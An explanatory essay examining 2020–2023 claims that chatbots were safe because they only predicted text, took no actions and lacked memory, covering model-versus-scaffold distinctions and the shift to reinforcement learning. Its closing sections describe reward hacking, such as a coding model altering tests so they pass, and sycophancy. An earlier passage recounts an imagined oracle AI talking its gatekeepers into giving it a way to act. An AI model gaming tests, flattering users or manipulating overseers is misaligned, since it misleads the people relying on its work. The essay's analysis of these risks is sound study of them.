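# Claims that chatbots were safe because they were passive, 2020–2023, and what became of them

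## What could a language model do by itself in 2020–2023?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. A chatbot, such as the ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2022, is a product that lets a person exchange messages with a language model. Between about 2020 and 2023, company leaders, commentators and some researchers said that such systems posed little danger of their own because they only predicted text, took no actions, kept no memory and worked in short sessions that a person started. A claim of this kind can be called a "passivity reassurance", because it infers safety from something the system does not do. Companies have since built the same sort of network into products that run code, store facts about their users and work for hours on one instruction. How much this changes how we read an old claim depends on whether "the system" meant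 the network alone, the chatbot, or also the ordinary software around both.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, takes the unfinished sentence "The first person to walk on the Moon was". Given that string, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Neil" should come out near the top. A separate piece of software picks a token from the list, adds it to the end of the string and feeds the longer string back in, whereupon "Armstrong" becomes very likely. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

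$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = p(x_1)\, p(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots p(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Strictly, then, the model only returns a list of probabilities. To produce a sentence, other software has to repeatedly choose a token from the list and run the model again. A later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024), calls this bare model "completely passive" and adds that it "doesn't do anything until it is embedded in a larger system".

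The network acquires its probabilities in pretraining. Software shows it a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to make that token more probable. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. About 60 per cent of the tokens came from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from other web pages, books and Wikipedia. OpenAI did not train GPT-3 separately for translation or arithmetic. A user who wanted a translation wrote a few examples into the prompt, and GPT-3 produced the translation by continuing the text. On a standard test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 86.4 per cent right when the prompt contained worked examples in a fill-in-the-blank format.

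A model that only continues text makes an awkward assistant, because on a web page one question may well be followed by another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this by training GPT-3 further on human ratings. Forty contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked alternative outputs from the model on some 33,000 prompts, and a second network learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 more prompts and the second network scored the answers. Reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever earns a higher score) then pushed the model towards high-scoring answers. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

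A language model trained on human ratings still outputs a list of probabilities for the next token, but raters' approval now helps determine which tokens are probable. Ouyang and colleagues stressed the difference between predicting the next token of a web page and following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". Shanahan thought the ratings changed little, because the model still represented the distribution of human language, only skewed towards words that raters would approve of. Both descriptions fit. Later reinforcement learning on tasks would also make tokens more probable when they led to success.

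### Why each request starts from nothing

Using a language model does not change it. Brown and colleagues ran all their tests on GPT-3 without changing its parameters, and whatever the model picked up from examples in one prompt did not carry over to the next. Engineers call such a system stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next unless somebody supplies the earlier text again. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, still described each request as "independent and stateless" in 2026.

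The guide illustrates the consequence with a knock-knock joke. The user opens the joke, the assistant asks who is there, and the user answers "Orange." To get a sensible reply, the developer's program has to send all three messages together. If it sends only the last one, the model receives only the name of a fruit. A chatbot appears to remember what someone told it five minutes ago because the product resends the transcript with every new message. This surprises developers too. In a forum post titled *Why does the chat completions endpoint not use a session ID?*, one wrote that they had expected OpenAI to "remember" the conversation under some identifier. OpenAI has since added an option to store the conversation on its own servers, which spares developers from resending it, but it still bills them again for the earlier tokens when they chain one response to the last.

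A product can resend only a limited amount of text. The context window, which is the text a model can take into account when it produces its next output, has a fixed maximum length, and OpenAI counts both input and output toward it. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, started with 4,096, and by August 2023 Microsoft (2023) was telling developers about newer models with up to 32,768. If each question and answer adds 200 tokens, a window of 4,096 is full after about twenty exchanges, and the product must then drop or condense the oldest ones. The limit has since grown considerably. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Character and Word Limits*, a third-party guide and not the most authoritative source, lists 1,050,000 tokens for two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models in 2026.

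### Model, interface, chat product, scaffold

People use "ChatGPT" or "the AI" to mean several things, four of which need separate names. The innermost is the model, which consists of the parameters and the calculation that turns a string of tokens into probabilities.

Developers reach the model through an application programming interface (API). Their programs send it text and get text back. OpenAI (2020) launched its first API in June of that year, for models of the GPT-3 family, and described it as "text in, text out". The API runs the loop that picks tokens one by one, so the customer receives a finished passage. A program can write the prompt, read the completion and send another prompt a second later, with no person involved. OpenAI reviewed customers' applications before they went live. It listed a human in the loop and limits on input and output length among the features that could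 make an application safer, and so treated both as decisions about the application.

The chat product adds another loop, which alternates between the person's messages and the model's replies, and text that the person never sees. In Shanahan's 2022 illustration, the hidden text introduces a conversation between a human and a clever, knowledgeable AI and gives two sample questions with answers. The user's question and the label for the AI's next line follow. A model that continues documents will tend to continue this one with an answer. The ChatGPT models worked similarly, with special markers instead of the speakers' names. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* shows an instruction, a question and the marker that opens the assistant's reply in a single string, and advises developers to stop the output at the marker that ends a message. When OpenAI opened the model to developers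 in March 2023, its *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* described it as the same model that ran in ChatGPT, so the loop and the hidden text were outside the network.

A scaffold is ordinary software around a model that carries out actions specified in the model's text. Each action, such as a search or a purchase, has to be written in a set format, and a piece of text in that format is called a tool call. An agent is a language model that a scaffold runs in a loop to pursue a goal. The model outputs a tool call, the scaffold executes it and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. The mechanism is close to that of a chat, except that the tool's result arrives where the person's next message would have been.

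Researchers had working scaffolds before ChatGPT existed. In SayCan, a 2022 robot system that Shanahan discusses, a language model scored how useful each of the robot's basic actions, such as finding a sponge, would be for cleaning up a spill. A separate module used the robot's sensors to rate how feasible each action currently was, and the robot attempted the action with the best combined score.

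In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind used "language agent" for a system that can only output text, which is nearly the opposite of what a company selling agents now means. They called a system that acts on a person's behalf a "delegate agent". They admitted that the distinction was fuzzy, because somebody could connect the text output to physical machinery.

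### The same string, printed and executed

Suppose that someone types "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday". The example is OpenAI's own, from its announcement of a tool-call format for developers in June 2023, as The Newsmen's *OpenAI releases generative text features with function calling capability* reports. The model answers with a line such as this:

`send_email(to: "Anya", body: "Would you like to get coffee next Friday?")`

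If a language model writes a `send_email` line addressed to Anya in a chat window, the line is only text and Anya receives nothing. She gets an email if a program watches for lines that begin with `send_email`, looks up the address in a contact list and passes the body to a mail server. Given the same input, the model performs the same calculation and produces the same characters in both cases, and only the software that receives them differs.

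Microsoft likewise told its customers that the models can generate function calls, but "it's up to you to execute them". Some developers never execute them. Willison (2023), in *Example of OpenAI function calling API to extract data*, describes a programmer who had the model write function calls only to get facts out of Los Angeles police news articles in a structured form, and ignored the calls. OpenAI had made the general point three months earlier, when it introduced plugins for ChatGPT. It wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text", and that to follow any instructions in that text "you need another process". With a plain chatbot, the other process is the reader, who may paste the code into a terminal, take the advice, or do neither.

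Training made tool calls more dependable. A scaffold can act only on text it can parse, and Microsoft notes that the latest versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had extra training on functions. But tool calls were possible before that training, since any customer of the 2020 interface could have written a program that searched GPT-3's completions for `send_email` and acted on what it found.

### Where the four properties belong

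Of the four properties behind the reassurances, only text prediction belongs wholly to the model. GPT-3 predicts text whether it runs in a laboratory or inside a robot, so this property can't be used to distinguish the two. In 2020, Brown and colleagues wrote in their discussion of the approach's limitations that useful systems, such as virtual assistants, "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions" than as making predictions.

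No language model could send an email by itself in 2020, and none can now. A product that contains a language model can send one once somebody attaches a scaffold, a program that executes the model's text. The claim "It takes no actions" is therefore about the scaffold, or the lack of one.

A language model is stateless in that its parameters do not change during use. Whether anything carries over from one chat to the next depends on the chat product or scaffold, which can save text and supply it to the model again. ChatGPT now does this, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats and saved memories among the sources the product draws on.

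The chat product kept sessions short and required a person to start them, because its loop waited for somebody to type. A developer using the API could have started a run from a timer instead. The model itself imposed one real constraint, since its context window held only 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, but a scaffold could continue past that limit by condensing old text into notes.

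## Who said language models were safe because they were passive, and what exactly did they say?

The oldest of these claims was about speech software. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five research problems concerning accidents, which they defined as unintended harm caused by a system's poor design. One of their three reasons for expecting these problems to matter more over time was that AI systems were becoming more autonomous. They wrote that systems that simply output a recommendation to a person, "such as speech systems", typically had "relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas a machine that controls an industrial process could do harm that people might be unable to correct or oversee.

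The implied reason is that a recommendation takes effect only if a person follows it. Amodei and colleagues drew the contrast in two sentences, four years before GPT-3, in a passage that argues for more safety research, and they hedged it with "typically" and "relatively". They also left security, privacy and economic effects to other researchers, so "limited potential to cause harm" refers to accidents, not to misuse by malicious users.

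In March 2021, after GPT-3 had appeared, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind returned to that passage. Most work on getting AI systems to do what people want had assumed a system that acts on someone's behalf, often in the physical world. Few researchers had studied systems that only produce text. Kenton and colleagues attributed this "perhaps" to a perception that such systems could do little serious harm, citing Amodei and colleagues, and said in the same sentence that they would challenge that perception. This is a guess about why researchers had neglected the subject, supported by one paper, and it doesn't show how many of them held the view.

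Kenton and colleagues objected that words can do damage without any machinery. A designer who chooses the wrong training data or objective may end up with a system that deceives or manipulates the people who read its output. But they also made the most careful version of the safety claim. They wrote that limiting a system to text limits its ability to take control of its surroundings, which might prevent some physical harms and makes such systems "arguably safer than delegate agents", which act on people's behalf.

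Kenton and colleagues then qualified this. They noted that somebody could wire the text to physical machinery, and they borrowed an objection from a 2012 paper by Armstrong and co-authors on an "Oracle AI", an imagined system of at least human intelligence that only answers questions. Armstrong and co-authors supposed that the oracle sat on a single computer, that its gatekeepers could reset it, and that it could read background information without altering it. They still thought it dangerous, because a sufficiently intelligent system might, for instance, talk its gatekeepers into giving it a way to act. Kenton and colleagues concluded that a restricted system seemed easier to control "on the face of it", and that safety researchers should therefore start with language agents. They added that digital products reach users faster than physical ones, which was a reason to start soon.

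### OpenAI and Sam Altman, 2022–2023

On 24 August 2022 OpenAI published a plan to train AI systems to do research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to follow human intentions. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu signed, calls language models particularly well suited to this work. It says they come with a great deal of knowledge about human values from the internet, and that "out of the box" they do not act independently or pursue goals of their own. It adds that they would not need unrestricted internet access to do the research.

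The words "out of the box" restrict the claim to a model as it leaves training, before anybody builds something around it. OpenAI was already doing this. The same document describes a model it had trained to browse the web and supply quotations and links. In the document's list of limitations, OpenAI also concedes that the least capable models that could help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned".

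Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar claim in a television interview with Rebecca Jarvis of ABC News on 15 March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4. Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023) reported that he did not share what it described as a common science-fiction fear of AI models that need no humans, make their own decisions and plot world domination. Altman said, "It waits for someone to give it an input" and "This is a tool that is very much in human control."

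Both sentences are in the present tense, and "it" most naturally means GPT-4 or the chatbot that ran it. Altman immediately added that he did fear which humans would be in control. He said that other developers would not apply OpenAI's safety limits and that society had "a limited amount of time" to work out a response. He was "particularly worried" about large-scale disinformation, and he thought that models could be used in cyberattacks as they got better at writing code. He also expected the product to change, and hoped the model would eventually be able to use the internet to separate fact from fiction.

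Two months later, on 16 May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature". He said this after Senator Richard Blumenthal asked him a question framed around jobs, though on its own the phrase sounds like an answer to people who fear a machine takeover. In *Transcript*, Hendrix (2023) records that Blumenthal first quoted an old statement of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, said that jobs were his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

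In his answer about jobs at the hearing, Altman said people should think of GPT-4 as a tool over which they had "a great deal of control", and then that it was good at "tasks, not jobs". He expected it to automate some jobs entirely and make many others more productive. So he was using the phrase about control to support a forecast about employment. The transcript was rushed, but GeekWire quotes the sentence in the same words.

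Later the same day he used the phrase again, this time in response to the fear of a takeover. Reporters asked him how quickly AI could become "self-aware" if Congress did not regulate it. Fox News quotes him as saying that there was "a huge amount of speculation on that question" and that people should "keep talking about this as a tool, not a creature", because it was so tempting to anthropomorphise it. He said the anxiety was understandable but the framing was wrong. He was still talking about how people should think about the technology, and he made no claim about what software anyone might connect to it.

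Altman was less reassuring elsewhere in the hearing. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared most that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong". When Senator Josh Hawley asked about elections, Altman said one of his greatest concerns was the models' ability to manipulate and persuade people, one conversation at a time. As Kenton and colleagues had argued, a chatbot can do that with text alone.

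IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, used the word "tool" for a different purpose, to argue that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. She said AI was "just a tool" at its core and told the senators that "these systems are within our control today". The same morning, Marcus brought up ChatGPT's new plugins and AutoGPT, a program that outside developers had since built to automate such systems. AutoGPT could go online directly and write code, and Marcus warned that its "increased powers of automation" might have hard-to-predict security consequences.

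### Noah Smith's argument, step by step

The blogger Noah Smith gave the fullest argument. In early March 2023, about a week before GPT-4 came out, he published *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, subtitled "It's just a chatbot, dude." (LLM stands for "large language model".) He was writing for readers of a general-interest newsletter, and arguing against people who took ChatGPT's success as a sign that AI would soon wipe out humanity.

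People who worry about AI risk had spent years thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Smith describes as a program that can do everything humans can do, but better. He begins by arguing that when a person talks well, we assume they have the rest of human intelligence too, and that we mistakenly assume the same of a chatbot. He compares this to the old gag with a fake hand in a sleeve, where the audience assumes there is an arm. Language models "just talk like a human", he writes. They could not do physics or play Go, and engineers had to build a different program for Go.

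Smith next argued that language models lack the autonomy of fictional AIs, which think all the time and so can decide to act unprompted. Language models "only fire up their processors when a human tells them to say stuff". Running a model continuously would be possible but expensive, and Smith saw no reason to think it would do anything except produce more and more text. He attributed human spontaneity to a constant stream of sights, sounds, conversations and thoughts, whereas a language model gets one narrow kind of input, at times people choose.

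Smith then discusses a disaster scenario that he attributes in part to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer who expects AI to kill everyone. In it, a group of AIs breaks into a bank and steals millions of dollars, poses as a university by disguising its internet address, orders proteins from an unsuspecting laboratory, and pays someone to release the resulting bacterium. Smith replies that language models cannot connect to a banking system or change their address "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do".

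In the second half of the essay, Smith asks how a language model that isn't an AGI might end humanity. He lists six ways the species could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons and robots, and considers what part a model could play in each. He argues that a military would have to be remarkably silly to let a chatbot's text decide whether to launch missiles. Robots don't act by reading text, so a language model can't instruct them as it can people. A terrorist could get instructions for a weapon from a chatbot, but only because the method was already in books or on the web, where a determined search would find it. Finally, he grants that it is "technically possible" for chatbots to talk people into destroying themselves, though he says this would require an autonomy that the models lacked. He adds that cults and despots already do this, and that a chatbot that started with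 smaller bad advice would put everyone on guard.

He concludes that no plausible path leads from language models to extinction "even if they gained autonomy", which they did not have and which he says "we don't know how to confer upon them". He argues that they only talk, and only when someone tells them to. But he concedes that AGI might kill us if anyone ever builds it, and that "some sort of autonomous multi-functional AI" short of AGI might too.

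Much of Smith's argument did not depend on passivity. His points about search engines and cults would apply equally to a model that ran all day, and they have to be judged on other evidence. The parts that do depend on passivity are weaker. Smith wrote that a model runs when a human tells it to, which was true of the ChatGPT window but not of OpenAI's API, where a program could send the prompts. His claim about robots was already out of date, because SayCan had used a language model to help steer a robot in 2022. His remark that nobody knew how to give a model autonomy was fair in March 2023 if autonomy means pursuing a goal reliably for days, but not if it means running without a person at the keyboard, which the API already allowed.

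In the sentence about the bank, Smith claims safety only as long as nobody builds the connection, and he gives no reason to think that nobody would. He does say that engineers might one day build an AI with many "senses" that is always thinking, but that language models were nowhere close to it.

One reader complained in a comment on the essay that hardly anyone in AI safety believed what Smith was refuting, because they saw language models as a milestone on the way to more powerful systems. Smith had partly anticipated this, noting that Yudkowsky would not claim that the products then on sale would destroy us. Chatbots could be harmless in March 2023 and still be a step toward something harmful. Smith's case against the second claim is mostly his doubt that language models had brought AGI any closer.

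### No goals, or no life

Smith later added a link to a post by Rohit Krishnan, another essayist, which he said put his ideas better than he had. Krishnan wrote about the question more than once. In *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, from the period after ChatGPT's release, he breaks the worry into factors, on the model of the Drake equation that astronomers use to think about the number of alien civilisations:

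$$\text{Scary AI} = I \times A_1 \times A_2 \times U_1 \times U_2 \times A_3 \times S \times D \times F$$

$I$ is the probability that a system has real intelligence. $A_1$ is the probability that it is agentic, meaning that it has its own goals and acts of its own accord, and $A_2$ is the probability that it can act successfully in the world. Other factors include the probabilities that it is uncontrollable, improves itself and deceives people. Krishnan multiplies the factors, so one close to zero makes the whole product small.

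Krishnan discussed ChatGPT under $A_1$. He wrote that it was "entirely reactive", and rightly so, because it had no inner self with its own motivations. He immediately doubted whether he could say that, and said only that it "doesn't seem to show one". On $A_2$, Smith had pointed to missing connections to banks, while Krishnan argued that current AI would fail at whatever it tried because it got history, geography, physics and causality wrong. He expected robots to help with this, and thought a recent system called RT-1 might be the first step.

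Because the equation multiplies nine factors, its result depends heavily on each one staying low. If someone sets $A_1$ at 0.01 because chatbots only react, and a later system raises it to 0.5, the result becomes fifty times larger even if the other factors stay the same. They would probably rise too, because a system that pursues goals competently is also more likely to succeed in the world. Krishnan treated the factors as changeable and described his equation as a way to start the debate.

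The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was much more categorical in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*) and available on the website of his firm, a16z. He writes that AI is a program like any other, which takes input, processes it and generates output. He says it "doesn't have goals" and doesn't want to kill anyone, because it is not alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will.

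Andreessen's claim covers all AI, present and future. He calls it superstition to think that AI will "at some point" develop a mind of its own and decide to kill us. His reason is that evolution has not primed AI to fight for survival, as it primed animals. This doesn't depend on prompts, text or tools. His description of a program that turns input into output would fit an autopilot as well as a chatbot. In a passage about censorship, he predicts that AI is "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world", which would be an odd prediction about a passive system. He also agrees with a standard warning, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things.

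Three weeks later Fortune (2023) reported Andreessen's view that AI was just a "technical development", and added that it "responds to prompts". Only the first phrase was quoted from Andreessen. The magazine's addition about prompts would lead its readers to think his argument was closer to Altman's than it was.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, supplied some of the vocabulary for the claim that language models were safe because they were passive, but he did not make the claim himself. In a LinkedIn post of 13 February 2023, he called current language models "reactive" and said that they neither planned nor reasoned. He was listing the models' shortcomings, including their habit of making things up, though out of context the post resembles Krishnan's remark about ChatGPT. At a Meta press day in Paris, he agreed with people who complained that such models were not safe: "They are right.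 It's not" (quoted by Al-Sibai). He thought that researchers would move on to a different kind of system.

### The four properties

The table sorts the statements by the property each speaker relied on. A dash means that the property does not appear in the statement.

| Speaker | Only predicts text, has no goals | Takes no actions | Keeps no memory | Runs briefly, when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
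| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | – | Stated, of speech systems | – | – |
| Kenton and colleagues, March 2021 | – | Stated, then qualified | – | – |
| OpenAI, August 2022 | Stated: no goals of its own | Partly: no need for unrestricted internet access | – | – |
| Noah Smith, March 2023 | Stated: only talks | Stated | – | Stated: only when told to |
| Sam Altman, March–May 2023 | Implied: "not a creature" | Implied: "a tool" | – | Stated: waits for input |
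| Rohit Krishnan, after ChatGPT's release | Stated, with doubts | Partly: too poor a grasp of the world | – | Stated: "reactive" |
| Marc Andreessen, June 2023 | Stated, of all AI | – | – | – |

These speakers based their safety claims on the system having no goals or only talking. None of them relied on prediction as such, though "It only predicts the next word" is the popular form of the reassurance. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, did bring up prediction in the ABC interview, but she was explaining why GPT-4 was so capable. "The goal is to predict the next word", she said, and from there she went on to the "understanding of language" that OpenAI was seeing in its models.

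The two research papers discuss actions by comparing kinds of system, and either comparison could remain true after someone had turned a language model into an agent. Kenton and colleagues would have moved the product from one class to the other. Only Smith names particular things that a language model could not do, such as getting into a bank, so his claim is the easiest to check against later products.

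The last column combines the idea that a person has to start the system with the idea that it stops soon afterwards. Altman, Smith and Krishnan all stated the first, but none of them stated the second. Smith came closest when he mentioned the expense of leaving a model running. The difference matters because a program that works all night on a single instruction fits the first idea but not the second. Short sessions were a background assumption, which anyone who had used ChatGPT could have supplied.

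None of these speakers said that chatbots were safe because they forgot. That argument is a reconstruction from how the products worked. Smith could have made it, since a chatbot that starts every conversation from nothing would have trouble carrying out a plot that takes months, but he did not mention memory. LeCun did, in later remarks that appear in The Decoder's *Meta's LeCun says students interested in next-gen AI shouldn't bother with LLMs*. He listed the lack of "persistent memory" among the reasons why language models will not lead to human-like intelligence, and he called the same models "intrinsically unsafe".

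## Is "it only predicts text" a reason to think a model safe?

Andreessen thought AI had no goals because evolution had not shaped it, and Krishnan thought ChatGPT had none because it seemed to have no inner self. The popular phrase "it only predicts text" contains a better reason, which comes from how developers train the model. In full, the argument runs:

1. Developers train a language model only to predict text.
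2. Predicting text earns the model nothing for changing anything in the world.
3. So the model has no reason to bring about one outcome rather than another.

This was a fairly good argument about GPT-3 when it had only been pretrained, but it is a poor one about the models on sale in 2026, mostly because developers no longer train them only to predict text.

### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining adjusts the network to lower a penalty, or loss, which depends on the probability that the network gave to each actual next token of a passage:

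$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. The right token adds about 0.69 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 if the network gave it 0.9.

The passage was written before training on it began, so the network's predictions can't change it. If it is a news report about an election, the predictions can't change the election result either. The network can't lower its loss by making the world more predictable, so pretraining never strengthens a tendency to influence events. The second step of the argument is therefore sound as a description of pretraining.

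Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team and had co-signed its August 2022 plan, made the same point in a podcast interview (Filan 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). He called next-token prediction a "very myopic objective" that doesn't necessarily force a model to pursue long-term goals, but said there was "no guarantee that it doesn't emerge somehow". A network may learn to compute things it wasn't rewarded for if they help with what it was rewarded for. For example, a network trained to predict the moves of strong chess players isn't rewarded for winning, but it will predict better if it can work out which moves win.

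### Predicting people who want things

Filan put an objection of this kind to Leike. People usually write because they want something. A scientist, for example, writes a paper to advance a research project and perhaps a career. A model that predicts such papers well might also acquire their writers' long-term goals.

Leike granted that this was "a good story of how that could emerge", but thought it would happen late. To predict text this way, a model would have to represent the writer as someone with long-term goals, work out how that person would pursue them and how the world would respond, and derive the next token from that. Training tends to find simpler methods first. His example was the induction head, a mechanism that appears early in training, even in small models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. Leike also noted that a network has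 a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before each token. He said researchers should still measure whether goals appear.

His reply gives a reason to expect goals to appear late, but not to rule them out. The limit on layers also applies only to the computation for each token. A model that writes out its working can read it back and continue from it, so it can spread a long calculation over thousands of tokens.

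Filan's objection could mean that a model acquires a goal of its own, which persists whatever text it is predicting, or only that a model writes like a goal-seeking person when the prompt calls for one. The second possibility requires much less of the model. If the prompt is a story in which a swindler writes to a widow, a good predictor will write a persuasive letter. It will write something quite different for the next prompt, so it has no lasting aim to get her money. But the letter could still persuade a real reader, and software built around the model could send it.

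A predictor can also supply plans. Suppose a prompt reads, "By Friday the shop had a thousand new customers, because on Monday the owner had". A good continuation names something that might have brought in a thousand customers. The model has no interest in the shop, but a program that carries out its continuations will act as though it were trying to win customers. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a thought experiment in which the owner of a text model has made the usual checks and isn't worried, because the model seems so far from an agent with its own goals. The danger in the story comes from very good answers, and an agent is only one form it can take.

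So the third step can be true of the model while the product as a whole still pursues an outcome. The evidence on lasting goals is more favourable to Leike. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* claims that the standard arguments about secretly scheming models provide practically no evidence that pretraining plus human feedback will eventually become unsafe by itself. It explicitly excludes models that developers train to be agents.

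Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is much more worried overall but agrees about pretraining. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he writes that training purely on prediction should produce "a predictor, not an agent", and that this has held as models grew substantially. At the start of 2024 he put the chance that pretraining alone would lead to catastrophic misalignment at 5–10 per cent, and by late 2025 he had lowered it to 1–5 per cent.

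### Leike's and Karnofsky's version

Jan Leike had argued for optimism in a post called "Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach", published on 5 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release. Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* preserves its opening. Leike wrote that a few years earlier, the path to AGI had seemed to be "training deep RL agents from scratch" in games and simulated worlds (RL is reinforcement learning). Developers would have trained those agents to maximise simple scores "such as survival and winning games", and the agents "wouldn't know much about human values".

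The post compares a language model with an agent whose score depends on survival. The agent has learned to keep itself running, and its developers must then teach it what people care about. The language model has been pretrained on a great deal of human writing on that subject, and its score didn't depend on survival. When Filan asked Leike in July 2023 whether he believed that language models were less goal-oriented, Leike said he did, "at least out of the box". OpenAI's August 2022 plan had used the same qualification.

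Leike still urged caution, writing in the December post that the burden of proof is always on "showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned". In March 2023 he asked publicly whether it was wise to "scramble to deeply integrate LLMs everywhere in the economy", as Willison recorded.

Leike also told Filan that developers could get useful research out of a model without giving it long-term goals. They could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and it would only have to "optimize over the next, I don't know, few thousand tokens". Ordinary software could then combine the results, as Auto-GPT did. Filan objected that nobody can choose the next experiment well without the larger aim in mind. Leike answered that developers could describe the aim in the prompt and still reward the model for each suggestion without waiting to see how the project turned out.

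OpenAI had recently tried something similar in mathematics, rewarding each step of a solution separately. Leike said it was "very unclear" whether this would work as well in the long run as rewarding only the right final answer. He acknowledged that short, separately judged tasks might make a model less capable, but thought OpenAI could accept that in an internal research assistant, which doesn't have to compete in a market. Commercial chatbots do have to compete, so his reasoning implies that companies selling language models would be under pressure to use the kind of training he hoped to avoid.

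In March 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, believed the most capable models had received a great deal of pretraining and very little reinforcement learning, and he considered this fortunate. He expected pretraining to give a model many human concepts, perhaps including what its supervisors really wanted. With so little reinforcement learning, he thought, developers had a good chance of scoring the model's behavior accurately, so it would have few opportunities to score better by deceiving or manipulating them.

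Karnofsky still thought danger was the likely default. He thought much depended on whether people judged each step a model took or only the result of a long episode (one bounded run of a model) that nobody had followed closely. He said training on the outcomes of long episodes was unwieldy at the time, and that the best models had not had much of it. He guessed that it would increase and make matters worse, but said he didn't know. He also pictured developers giving a model access to a command line and letting it delegate work to copies of itself, without further training. He later discussed the subject again in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, which has a chapter titled "Will reinforcement learning make everything worse?"

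### From predicting text to completing tasks

In reinforcement learning, a score for the model's own text takes the place of the actual next token. In the simplest method, training moves the parameters in this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big]$$

$J$ is the average score that training is meant to raise, $y$ is everything the model wrote in one episode, and $R(y)$ is that episode's score. The sum is the adjustment that would make the model's own choices more probable, and the score determines how strongly to apply it. This training credits a token for its results, which may come thousands of tokens later, whereas in pretraining the right answer was a token that somebody had already written.

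The human-feedback training of 2022 already worked this way on a small scale. Each episode was a single reply, scored by an estimate of how much a human rater would like it. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts. For GPT-3, one pass over them would produce about 15 million tokens if every reply were 500 tokens long, and even ten passes would be about 0.05% of the 300 billion tokens in pretraining. That fits Karnofsky's description. But a rater's approval is also an outcome, and a model can get it by flattery. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a consequence of how developers build these models.

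A larger change came in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. Software can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a program against tests, so the score used in reinforcement learning can depend on success rather than on whether a person liked the reply. Three months after OpenAI reported on o1, *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* called this use of reinforcement learning concerning. Its author had hoped that laboratories would stick to "pure language modeling". The paper did not object to human feedback, provided that it didn't dramatically increase what a model could do.

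Developers then extended the method to office work. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) described "an entire supply chain of companies building RL environments" to teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. An environment is a practice workplace with tools and a way of scoring the result. Some of the tokens a model produces there are tool calls, which change files or web pages, and the score can depend on the final state of those files. Developers were now rewarding models for producing particular results, though only in practice workplaces. By then neither of the argument's first two steps described how companies trained their leading models.

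A score can also reward something that its designer did not intend. For example, a coding task might give one point if all the tests pass. In this invented case, trying to fix the bug works in 10 per cent of attempts, while altering the tests so that they always pass works in 90 per cent. Altering the tests scores nine times as much on average, so training will make it more common. Researchers call this reward hacking. Hubinger reports that models have become misaligned "entirely naturally" through reward hacking during training, and that this has happened in environments that companies use to train real products, though he does not give rates. He adds that researchers have begun to find remedies. One is inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to associate the shortcut with misbehaving.

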